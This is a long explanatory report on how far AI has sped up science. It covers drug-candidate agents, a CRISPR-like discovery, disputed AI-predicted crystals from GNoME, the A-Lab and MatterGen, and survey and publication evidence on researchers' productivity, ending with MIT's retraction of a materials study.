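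The idea's novelty is also debatable. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis. Google DeepMind (2026) replies, in effect, that only a handful of papers had linked one of them to liver fibrosis, which made the connection hard to find. Guan and colleagues added the drugs at the same time as the protein that causes scarring, so their experiment can't show whether the drugs would reverse a patient's existing scars.

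KIRA6 was the drug in the leukaemia tests with no earlier evidence behind it. It halved the growth of the most sensitive leukaemia cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for the non-leukaemic control cells. But two of the other three leukaemia cell lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough to treat them would have harmed the control cells first. Binimetinib, one of the drugs experts had picked from the list of 30, was powerful in most of the cell lines, but an earlier trial had found that it did little on its own for patients who had already had many treatments. Gottweis and colleagues suggest giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which would take another trial to test.

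These success rates are hard to judge without comparing them with the rates for drugs chosen at random or by oncologists without AI. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, so three successes out of five could be excellent or ordinary.

Unlike Co-Scientist, Robin also analysed experimental results and used them to choose the next drugs to test. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds of drug tests. Robin first proposed treating dry macular degeneration by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Researchers tested ten drugs that might do this, and Robin picked the best. It then suggested an experiment to find which genes that drug affected, and proposed ten more drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

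The project took two and a half months, including the time to build Robin. It was fast partly because the drugs already existed, the cell test was quick, and the researchers stopped long before testing on patients. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that FutureHouse itself does not consider the result a bold leap and wants further validation.

Robin's analysis also needed checking. In the preprint *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb and colleagues report that Robin found a 7.5-fold increase in debris clearance with ripasudil, whereas people who analysed the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. A later account, *Put the Lab in the Loop*, gives Robin's figure as 1.89 and the human figure as 1.75. Since the human figure didn't change, the correction probably came from a better analysis rather than a new experiment. In both accounts, the drug increased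 clearance, but a team that believed the 7.5-fold figure might have rushed into the wrong follow-up experiments.

### A CRISPR-like system with no known function

Bacteria use CRISPR systems, which biologists adapted for gene editing, to recognise and cut the DNA of viruses. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. That is nearly 20,000 agent-hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. The agents could work so fast because laboratories around the world had already sequenced the DNA.

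As of early October, nobody knew what the system does, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). Its resemblance to CRISPR is a good reason to investigate, but someone has to make the enzymes and see what, if anything, they cut. Until then, the system is a discovery in a sequence database and an untested candidate for editing genes.

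Credit for the discovery is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times, September 2026).

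The proof about fluids led to a similar dispute. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, which OpenAI denies having seen. These disputes affect any estimate of how much time AI saves, because the 21 or 88 hours that the agents spent on a project leave out most of the work if people had already done the hard part.

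### Why these problems suited software

AlphaFold and the weather models had large collections of existing measurements to learn from. They also had a clear *score*, a number that measures how good an answer is, such as the distance between predicted and measured atom positions or the difference between forecast and actual temperatures. Testing a new answer took little extra work, because somebody had already made the measurements or would make them anyway. People supplied all of this, and King points out that humans normally give a predictive model its problem, its data and its measure of success.

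A score is most useful when it also reliably shows whether a solution works. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind agent, writes programs, keeps those that score best and uses them to produce better ones. Kohli reports that on more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution 75% of the time and beat it 20% of the time. In mathematics, a program that calculates the score can also determine whether the solution is valid. Google DeepMind notes that a high score for a new catalyst only means it is worth testing, because a chemist still has to make and measure it. Co-Scientist's Elo ratings are even less of a check, because they aren't based on any measurement.

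Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draws the same contrast between mathematics, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, and biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

cost of one correct candidate = (g + c) / q

Here g is the cost of generating a candidate, c is the cost of checking it, and q is the share of candidates that are right. Suppose a candidate costs $1 to generate and one in a thousand is right. If a check also costs $1, each correct candidate costs $2,000. If a check requires $10,000 of laboratory work, each correct candidate costs about $10 million.

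Making candidates free to generate would save only $1,000 of that $10 million. Raising the share of correct candidates from one in a thousand to one in ten would cut the total to about $100,000. So producing huge numbers of poor guesses can be worthwhile in mathematics, but a laboratory needs a few good ones. Co-Scientist and Robin would be very valuable if they reliably made better guesses than experts, but the tests so far are too small to establish that.

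Stanford HAI's *AI Index* reaches the related conclusion that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields with strong data infrastructure, not in those with the most sophisticated mathematical or physical models. AlphaFold fits this pattern very well. Weather forecasting fits too, though the AI there learned from excellent physical models as well as excellent data.

Mathematics is an exception, since its recent successes did not depend on a large archive of measurements. Software can check formal proofs quickly, which can make up for a shortage of data. Kohli explains that people had written too few formal proofs to train on, so AlphaProof's developers used a language model to translate ordinary problems into the formal language Lean, and AlphaProof produced the proofs itself. A chemist can't do the same with a reaction, because a program that invents reaction data can't check whether the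 data are true.

A large dataset isn't enough if it doesn't contain the answer. Scientific American gives the example of dark matter, whose nature an AI could learn only with observations from a physical detector.

The pattern in the *AI Index* also partly reflects what researchers chose to work on. Kohli says that protein folding had "all the right ingredients" for AI. Teams prefer problems like that, so their successes are a poor guide to how fast AI would solve a typical problem in the laboratory. Materials prediction has large databases and a clear score, but only an experiment can confirm that a new crystal exists. The final check on a new drug is a clinical trial.

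## What happened when AI-predicted materials were made in the laboratory?

On 29 November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. The same day, a team in Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists soon disputed both results, and in January 2026 the Berkeley team corrected its paper.

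### How a computer predicts a crystal

A crystal consists of a small group of atoms that repeats in all three dimensions. To predict a new one, a model proposes which atoms the group contains and where they sit. Researchers then estimate the crystal's energy with DFT and compare it with mixtures of other compounds that contain the same elements in the same proportions:

decomposition energy = energy of the crystal − energy of the lowest-energy mixture

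The A-Lab tried to make Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel. The same atoms could instead form a mixture of three parts magnesium oxide and one part nickel oxide. If the crystal has less energy than this and every other mixture the atoms could form, its decomposition energy is negative. Researchers then call it stable, because it can't lower its energy by breaking up.

This test usually describes the crystal at absolute zero, although chemists make most ceramics in hot furnaces. It also assumes that each atom has a definite place, which is often wrong. It doesn't show how to make the material or whether it would be useful. Some materials that fail the test still last, such as diamond, which has slightly more energy than graphite.

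### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), which introduced GNoME, reports that experimenters had previously found about 20,000 crystals that pass the stability test, and that simple computer searches had raised the total to 48,000. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* (2026) describes GNoME's two ways of finding candidates. One modified known crystals, sometimes by replacing only some of the atoms of an element. The other predicted whether a chemical formula was likely to be stable before anyone had worked out a structure for it.

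Neural networks discarded the weak candidates, and DFT checked the rest. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that the "discovery rate", the share of the networks' predictions that DFT confirmed, rose from under 10% to over 80%. This shows a large saving in computing time, but not how often a chemist would succeed in making the materials.

Many of the 2.2 million crystals would break up into others on the same list. About 380,000 would remain stable, and DeepMind gave them to the Materials Project, a public database. In Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*, two of the researchers compared the full list to about 800 years' worth of knowledge. That comparison is generous, because much of what chemists know about existing crystals is how to make them and what they do.

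DeepMind's main evidence from the laboratory was that other researchers had already made 736 of the crystals. Berkeley Lab quotes Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led DeepMind's materials team, as saying that these "concurrent, independent" experiments showed that laboratories could make GNoME's discoveries. The experiments support the predictions because GNoME and the chemists arrived at the same crystals separately. For the same reason, they can't show that GNoME sped up anyone's work. They also don't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make all 380,000 crystals.

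In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the list and found "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". The Stack reports that they also objected to the word "materials" but still saw potential in AI. Their most specific criticism was that many entries put different metals in a regular order that real crystals are unlikely to have. The same problem was central to the dispute about the A-Lab.

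### Seventeen days in the A-Lab

The Berkeley team reported 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets in the original version of their paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The corrected version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), explains how they chose the targets. They took crystals that the Materials Project listed as theoretical and removed any whose composition appeared in a handbook or in recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. They kept those that should survive in air and whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

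The lab's software based its first recipes on those for similar compounds. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and ground up the products. An attempt counted as a success if the target compound made up more than half of the sample. If the first recipes failed, an algorithm worked out which ingredients had reacted with each other and looked for a better recipe.

This worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first recipes produced glassy samples, and at a lower temperature the ingredients turned into calcium phosphate and iron phosphate. Combining those two would release only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom, too little to drive the reaction. The algorithm tried other ingredients and found a route through a different intermediate compound, which could still release 77 meV per atom. That route produced the target with a 75% yield.

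The lab then had to find out what it had made. It used X-ray diffraction, which relies on the fact that X-rays reflecting off layers of atoms reinforce one another only at certain angles:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between layers, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Each kind of crystal has its own set of distances, so it produces its own pattern of peaks. If a powder contains several kinds of crystal, their patterns overlap.

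The software had no measured patterns for its targets, so the team simulated them from the predicted structures. DFT overestimated the crystals' volumes by about 4% on average, which would put the peaks at the wrong angles, so another set of neural networks corrected the sizes before the patterns were simulated. For each crystal that might be in the powder, the team simulated 200 patterns with realistic flaws and trained a network to recognise them.

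A second program estimated how much of each crystal was present using *Rietveld refinement*, which adjusts a model of the sample until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. According to the supplement to the paper by Szymanski and colleagues, the program's developers had trained it on only eight patterns, all from samples of the same compound, and tested it on three simple mixtures.

### When two metals share the same places

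Robert Palgrave of University College London questioned the A-Lab's results within days, then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton to re-examine them. The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the lab had made no new materials.

Their main explanation was *disorder*. In many crystals, two metals occupy the same set of positions at random, like copper and zinc in brass. Standard DFT calculations need a specific atom in every position, so the Materials Project lists only ordered versions. Software can therefore present an ordered version as a new compound even though chemists had made the disordered one decades ago.

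Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and chemists have studied the mixtures for years. The predicted crystal, Mg₃NiO₄, has its magnesium and nickel in a regular pattern, which should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The A-Lab's sample had no such peak.

The spacing of the atoms also pointed to an ordinary mixture. In such mixtures, the width a of the repeating unit changes almost in proportion to the composition. If x is the share of magnesium among the metal atoms, then in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre):

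a = 4.214x + 4.172(1 − x)

The sample's unit cell was 4.203 ångströms wide, which gives a magnesium fraction (x) of 0.74. This is close to the 75% magnesium in the recipe, so the powder looks just like the familiar mixture.

Temperature helps to explain why disorder wins. A hot material settles into the state with the lowest *free energy*, E − TS, where E is energy, T is temperature and S is entropy, which is larger when the atoms have more possible arrangements. At absolute zero the second term vanishes, so the stability test ignores it. For completely random mixing, the entropy per metal atom is

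S = −k[x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

where k is Boltzmann's constant. With three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, at the 1,000 °C that the A-Lab used, TS comes to 62 meV per metal atom, or 31 meV per atom with the oxygen included. Random mixing therefore wins unless it raises the energy by more than 31 meV per atom. By the team's own calculation, forming the ordered crystal would release only 11 meV per atom.

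X-rays could hardly have settled the question in other samples. Five of the reported compounds contained lead, antimony and one other metal. In one of them that metal was tin, which X-rays can barely distinguish from antimony because a tin atom has 50 electrons and an antimony atom has 51. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five compounds in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues point out that the compounds are related to Naples Yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

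They found four kinds of problem among the 36 compounds that the original paper classed as full successes:

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated X-ray pattern fitted the measurements very poorly | 18 |
| The fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the metals were in order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
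| The compound itself was already known | 3 |

Some compounds had several of these problems, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none. That compound wasn't entirely new either, because mineralogists described a natural form of it in 2023, after the Berkeley team had submitted its paper.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they don't claim that their own fits are definitive. But their more general point doesn't depend on the details of each fit. To show that a sample contains a new compound, researchers have to check that known compounds don't fit the data just as well as the new one.

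### What the correction changed

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he provided more data and maintained that the lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told the magazine the method was very interesting but that a knowledgeable person still needed to check what it had made.

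*Nature* published the correction in January 2026, according to Dairaghi in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that they dropped one of the 41 reported successes because they had included the compound in the training data by mistake. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns for the other 40 by hand and confirmed 36, while four were inconclusive. The success rate fell from 41 out of 58 (71%) to 36 out of 57 (63%). They also explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the paper's title no longer includes the word "novel".

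Much of the critics' case still holds after the correction. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of the target as a success, so a confirmed success can be a compound that chemists already knew. The confirmed 36 are also a different set from the 36 in the critics' analysis, which included two compounds that people had finished by hand.

The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of each target or of something close to it. Sorting the 57 targets by whether the team found such a report gives a revealing result:

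| | Reported as made | Not made |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier report of the same or a closely related compound | 38 | 6 |
| No earlier report found | 4 | 9 |

The 42 compounds in the "made" column include the four inconclusive ones and the two that people finished. Even on this generous count, the success rate was 86% for compounds with a precedent and 31% for those without one. Chemists have probably already made many of the easy compounds, so the remaining ones tend to be harder. The 31% is therefore probably the better guide for the hundreds of thousands of crystals on GNoME's list, though it comes from only 13 compounds.

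The A-Lab's work was still useful, because its recipe software found workable recipes for most of the compounds without access to those earlier reports. It did this by trying 353 recipes, only 30% of which produced their target.

Problems with synthesis caused most of the failures. Of the 17 targets that the lab couldn't make, 11 failed because the ingredients reacted too slowly. The lab held samples at their final temperature for just four hours and couldn't regrind and reheat them, as a chemist often would. When people reground the samples or used a higher temperature, two of the 11 formed. Two other targets failed because an ingredient evaporated or the product turned to glass.

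Errors in the calculations probably explain three more failures. For example, DFT rated LaMnO₃ as highly unstable, although chemists make it routinely. That error made a related target, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, look stable when it probably isn't. Among all 57 targets, Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relationship between the calculated stability and whether the lab succeeded. Nearly all had passed the stability test, so the remaining differences in stability were of little use for predicting which ones the lab could make.

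Better data on how reactions proceed could help. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab is installing furnaces that will monitor reactions as they happen. The researchers now see only the ingredients and the final product.

### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

Microsoft's MatterGen, which its developers described in January 2025, generates crystal structures from scratch, and users can ask for particular properties. To test it, the developers had one of its predicted materials made, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆. They reported that the sample was a disordered version of the predicted structure, the kind of disorder that the A-Lab's software had missed.

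Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the sample made from MatterGen's prediction was a known compound. In 1971, chemists first reported a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. It has the same crystal structure as the sample and was in the database the developers used to check for novelty. MatterGen's training data also contained three ordered versions of this oxide. The check seems to have missed the match because the same crystal can look different when described with a different repeating unit.

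The sample's composition is in dispute too. The predicted compound has one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, so tantalum would make up 33% of the metal atoms. Juelsholt's analysis of the developers' X-ray data gives 43%, which is closer to the 50% in the known compound. The developers had assumed that the atoms were perfectly still, which is impossible and can distort the estimated proportions. Juelsholt acknowledges that the 43% figure could also be wrong, because the developers didn't describe their instrument in enough detail.

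Whether a new ratio of two metals counts as a new material is partly a question of definition. If every tiny change to a known mixture counted, the number of new materials could be endless, but a particular ratio can be valuable if it makes the material better. This one apparently didn't, because the developers measured a *bulk modulus*, or resistance to compression, of 169 gigapascals, while the known compound reaches 181.

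Juelsholt didn't contact the developers before publishing, so the paper doesn't include their side. He praises them for discussing disorder openly and for releasing their data, which made the reanalysis possible. He found no other known compounds among MatterGen's published predictions, apart from some iron oxides that the developers had already flagged as probably disordered. One bad example doesn't show that most of MatterGen's predictions are already known compounds. But the developers missed the match in a compound they had chosen to demonstrate what the system could do.

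### From a new compound to a useful one

Smaller projects have produced new crystals with less controversy. Dairaghi describes a 2024 search led by Joseph Montoya of the Toyota Research Institute, in which AI screening cost about $2.50 in electricity for each compound it identified, not counting the computers or the laboratory work. The researchers picked six candidates to make and reported one new crystal, a compound of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. In 2025 another team, led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, made two new oxides. The small number of finished crystals suggests that most of the effort went into the laboratory work.

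A new crystal also needs a useful property. The Berkeley search for battery materials, run by some of the A-Lab's builders, found several compositions that conduct lithium ions, but not well enough for a practical battery.

The main cases went wrong at different steps:

| Case | Prediction | Synthesis | Identification | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME's list | Many entries assume an unlikely order | Other laboratories had made 736 by 2023 | Depends on the laboratory | Little evidence |
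| A-Lab's 36 confirmed compounds | Often missed disorder | Worked | Often took known compounds for new ones | Not the aim |
| A-Lab's 17 failures | Probably wrong for three | The main obstacle | Rarely the problem | Not the aim |
| MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆ | Missed disorder | Probably gave a different ratio of metals | Missed the known compound | Less resistant to compression than the known compound |
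| Chen and colleagues' sodium compound | Right structure, wrong conductivity | Worked | Worked | Conducted poorly |

Software could fix some of these problems without new experiments. A better search of old papers would have identified many of the compounds that were already known. Winn (2026), in *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world*, reports that MIT researchers have added a step to crystal-generating models that is meant to keep their designs stable and practical. Juelsholt thinks AI could also greatly reduce the computing needed to calculate disorder.

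Laboratories will sometimes need another instrument to identify a material, because better software can't distinguish two metals that X-rays can't tell apart. The A-Lab's team has since changed its software to send ambiguous X-ray results to a human expert. This makes the results more reliable, but the robots can then produce samples faster than people can check them. The A-Lab made its compounds in 17 days, and the correction that settled how many it could count came more than two years later.

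## Has AI sped up scientists' work as a whole?

The cases so far are individual projects, and people tend to write about projects that went unusually well or badly. To find out whether research in general is moving faster, several groups have surveyed scientists, analysed their conversations with AI and counted their papers.

### Seven hours a week

Codreanu and colleagues, a team from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT FutureTech and several universities, surveyed 637 working scientists in the United States and Britain, in fields from physics to medicine and social science. They also examined 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models and catalogued 2,690 specialised models, such as AlphaFold. About 360,000 of the interactions probably concerned real research, according to DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the study. Data analysis and modelling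 was the most common use, at about 42%.

| What the scientists reported | Result |
|---|---|
| Using AI every day | 47% |
| Average time saved | 6.9 hours a week |
| Higher output, for themselves or their laboratory, over three years | More than 80% |
| Main bottleneck has moved to a later stage of research in the past two years | 44% |
| Growing backlog of untested hypotheses | 41% |
| Physical experiments and data collection are the main bottleneck | 24% |
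| Spending over a quarter of the saved time on checking AI output | 46% of those who save time |

Someone who works 45 hours a week and saves 6.9 hours can do in 45 hours what used to take about 52, a speed-up of 1.15. If a quarter of the saved time goes on checking, the speed-up is about 1.1. The survey respondents put much of the saved time back into research, including about a fifth, or roughly an hour and 20 minutes a week, into running experiments and collecting data. The extra time helps if a laboratory is short of staff, but not if it is short of equipment such as furnaces.

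OpenAI's study of academic ChatGPT users produced larger numbers. The scientists who answered its survey thought ChatGPT let them finish research tasks almost twice as fast, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese-language account of *Nature*'s report on the study. The two results are compatible, because a scientist who does 14 hours of work a week at twice the speed saves seven hours. About half of OpenAI's respondents also expected some discoveries to come three to six years earlier. For a discovery that would otherwise take ten years, that guess amounts to a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.5 times.

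All these figures rely on scientists' own estimates. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom 许 quotes, says that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. A 2025 experiment supports the first claim. The research organisation METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Afterwards the programmers thought that AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to treat the seven hours with caution.

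The samples are also a problem. Codreanu and colleagues recruited scientists through online panels, which Hall points out may have brought in too many frequent AI users. OpenAI's respondents had signed up for a special ChatGPT plan. Both studies come from companies that sell AI, but the companies published some unflattering results, including the time spent on checking, which makes it less likely that they left out bad news.

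### Checking costs more in some fields than others

In biology, checking an AI's answer may take weeks in a *wet lab*, where people handle chemicals or living material. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu says that scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on checking. He expects better models to reduce this work but not remove it, because replication and clinical tests are part of how science establishes its findings.

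Among physical scientists and engineers, 30% named experiments and data collection as their main bottleneck, compared with 24% of the whole sample. DeepTech also reports that researchers in many fields spend nearly eight hours a week on this work. But working hours understate how much the work delays a project, because a furnace can run all day while taking up little of anyone's time.

Scientists hardly use AI for the physical part of their work. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. One of its lead authors is Benjamin Jones, whose model of research spending appeared earlier. According to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), data analysis made up 34% of sessions in the ordinary Claude apps and 48% in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The team also surveyed 528 researchers, who rated generating ideas and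 collecting data as the most important tasks but seldom used Claude for either. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) sums up the pattern by saying that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they find hardest.

Jones and coauthors then modelled how much this could increase research output. In statistics and computer science, AI's present abilities could roughly double output, and automating every non-physical step could multiply it by as much as 15 or 16. They present these figures as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts. These fields also have few physical steps, so they can avoid most of the limit that Amdahl's law sets for a chemistry laboratory.

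### Cheap conjectures and slow refutations

The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances when people make bold conjectures and then try to refute them. In a July 2026 essay, Google DeepMind described AI agents as "conjecture machines" that produce plausible ideas easily, while refuting an idea still takes equipment, institutions and time. For example, an agent can propose a gene that might reverse the ageing of cells, but someone has to grow the cells to find out whether it does. According to the essay, the gap between proposing ideas and testing them is widening in most fields.

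The survey, published two months later, partly supports this. If producing ideas were getting easier more quickly than testing them, backlogs should grow and bottlenecks should move towards the laboratory, and more than 40% of scientists reported each of these changes. But most scientists didn't report a growing backlog, and even among physical scientists and engineers, 70% named something other than experiments and data collection as their main bottleneck. The survey also isn't a fully independent test, because two of its authors, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Catherine Pollard, were among the people Google DeepMind consulted for the July essay.

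A growing backlog also isn't necessarily bad. DeepTech describes a hypothetical research group that used to propose 10 candidates a month and test 8 of them. With AI, it proposes 100 and tests 10. If one candidate in ten is right and the group picks at random, its successes rise only from 0.8 to 1 a month. If it can rank the candidates well enough to triple the success rate of the ten it tests, it gets 3 successes a month, even though 90 candidates go untested.

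Codreanu told Gamble that his team had not measured the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. He is optimistic that AI can help rank them by feasibility, novelty and expected value. But these criteria conflict, since the easiest idea to test is often the least interesting.

AI could also cut the backlog by rejecting bad ideas before they reach the laboratory, but it may not be very good at this yet. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Evans and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses from AI systems. They also examined 39 million papers and found that after ChatGPT appeared, the range of ideas narrowed and claims that something has no effect became rarer. The timing alone can't show that ChatGPT caused either change. But if AI systems do favour positive claims, they will add ideas to test without helping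 scientists rule any out.

### More papers on fewer topics

Counting publications avoids relying on self-reports. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026). They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, from early machine learning to today's chatbots. Scientists who used these methods published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.4 years earlier.

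The threefold difference probably exaggerates how much AI helps any one scientist. Ambitious people in well-funded groups publish more anyway, and they may also be the first to try new methods. A better comparison follows the same people over time, as Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues did in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), using about two million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). They looked for signs of AI-written text in the abstracts and compared each author's output before and after their first paper with such signs. Output rose by about a third on a preprint server for physics, mathematics and computing, and by more than half on servers for biology and social science.

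That method has its own weakness, because scientists may start using AI just when they have several papers to write up. More importantly, the number of papers does not measure the number of discoveries. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among AI-assisted papers, those with more sophisticated writing were less likely to be published, the reverse of the usual pattern. Readers can no longer take good prose as a sign of careful work.

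Hao and colleagues also measured the range of topics by placing each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The AI papers covered a range about 5% narrower than other papers, and the papers that built on them engaged with one another 22% less. One likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws people towards the same established problems.

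A 5% narrowing is small, and it might be useful if scientists are concentrating on problems they can now solve. The survey by Codreanu and colleagues suggests that AI is also having a less healthy effect, since nearly half of the scientists said it encouraged them to choose safer projects and fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to take risks. More than 60%, however, said AI had broadened their research. James Evans of the University of Chicago, who also has a Google affiliation, worked on both the *Nature* paper and the study of AI hypotheses, so the two papers' agreement about narrowing is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

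### Can output rise while progress does not?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this worry further in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet by the measures they cite, scientific progress has stayed constant or slowed. They conclude that the bottleneck must be something other than the production of papers. If so, using AI to produce more of them would do little to speed up science.

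They think that AI could even make the delay worse. In crowded fields, researchers cite the papers that are already famous, so new ideas get less attention. AI also introduces errors that reviewers miss. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor collected evidence of *leakage* from 30 fields. Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into a model's training and makes the model look more accurate than it is. Their last concern is that good predictions can keep a bad theory in use. Astronomers once kept the Earth at the centre of their models by adding more circles to the planets' paths. An earlier version of ChatGPT Pro also resorted to circles when Panchekha tested it with disguised planetary data.

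In Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, the physicist Nick McGreivy says he planned to use neural networks to solve the equations that describe fluids and other physical systems, after reading papers that reported impressive results. The method often failed on his problems. He and a colleague later reviewed 76 papers that claimed a neural network had beaten a standard solver on fluid equations, and found that 60 of them had compared it with a weak competing method. Each of those papers added to scientific output, but many of the reported speed-ups would shrink or disappear in a fair comparison. Anandkumar's figures for the speed of neural operators also need to be checked to see whether the comparison was fair.

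Scientists' incentives can lead them to adopt AI even when they don't expect it to improve their work. In a 2025 survey reported in Issues in Science and Technology (2026), 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work. Adopting such a tool can still be reasonable if employers and funders reward speed and volume.

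Two good replies to Narayanan and Kapoor are that progress is very hard to measure and that one well-known sign of a slowdown is in doubt. In 2023 Michael Park and colleagues reported that papers had become less "disruptive", meaning less likely to make later authors stop citing older work. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues traced much of the decline to old papers whose reference lists were missing from the database.

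Progress can also stay steady despite growing effort because problems get harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The extra effort wasn't wasted, since chips would have improved more slowly without it. On this view, AI that multiplies researchers' effort is what science needs, provided that it multiplies the kinds of effort that progress depends on.

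Mathematics is the clearest evidence against applying Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to every field. Mathematicians had posed the Navier–Stokes problem long before an AI solved it, so nobody can dismiss the solution as just another paper. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) attributes the recent acceleration in theoretical computer science partly to automatic checking, and argues that other sciences would have to deal with their own validation bottlenecks for a similar speedup. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the tollbooth. Their argument is probably wrong for fields where software can check the results, but it remains plausible for fields that need a laboratory.

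A lack of visible progress so far is weak evidence either way. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman writes that AI is everywhere except in the productivity statistics, adapting a remark that the economist Robert Solow made about computers in 1987. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after companies had spent years reorganising their work around computers. Laboratories may also need years to reorganise around AI before their work speeds up, or their experiments may take just as long however they reorganise.

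### The study that seemed to settle it

In November 2024, a paper seemed to provide the missing evidence. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, described a large American company that had given 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for designing materials. Teams had supposedly received the tool at randomly chosen times, so he could compare those who had it with those still waiting. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product prototypes. The best scientists, he wrote, nearly doubled their output, while the weakest gained little, apparently because they couldn't tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing.

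These results answered almost every objection to the evidence above. They came from a randomised comparison instead of people's impressions, and they covered the path from ideas on the computer to a product. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the work publicly, and newspapers and *Nature* reported it. Google DeepMind's essay *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) linked to the work the same month.

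In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research took doubts about the paper to Acemoglu and Autor, who alerted MIT. The university reviewed the paper confidentially and announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and from the journal considering it, and said that the author was no longer at MIT. It didn't explain what the review had found, citing student privacy.

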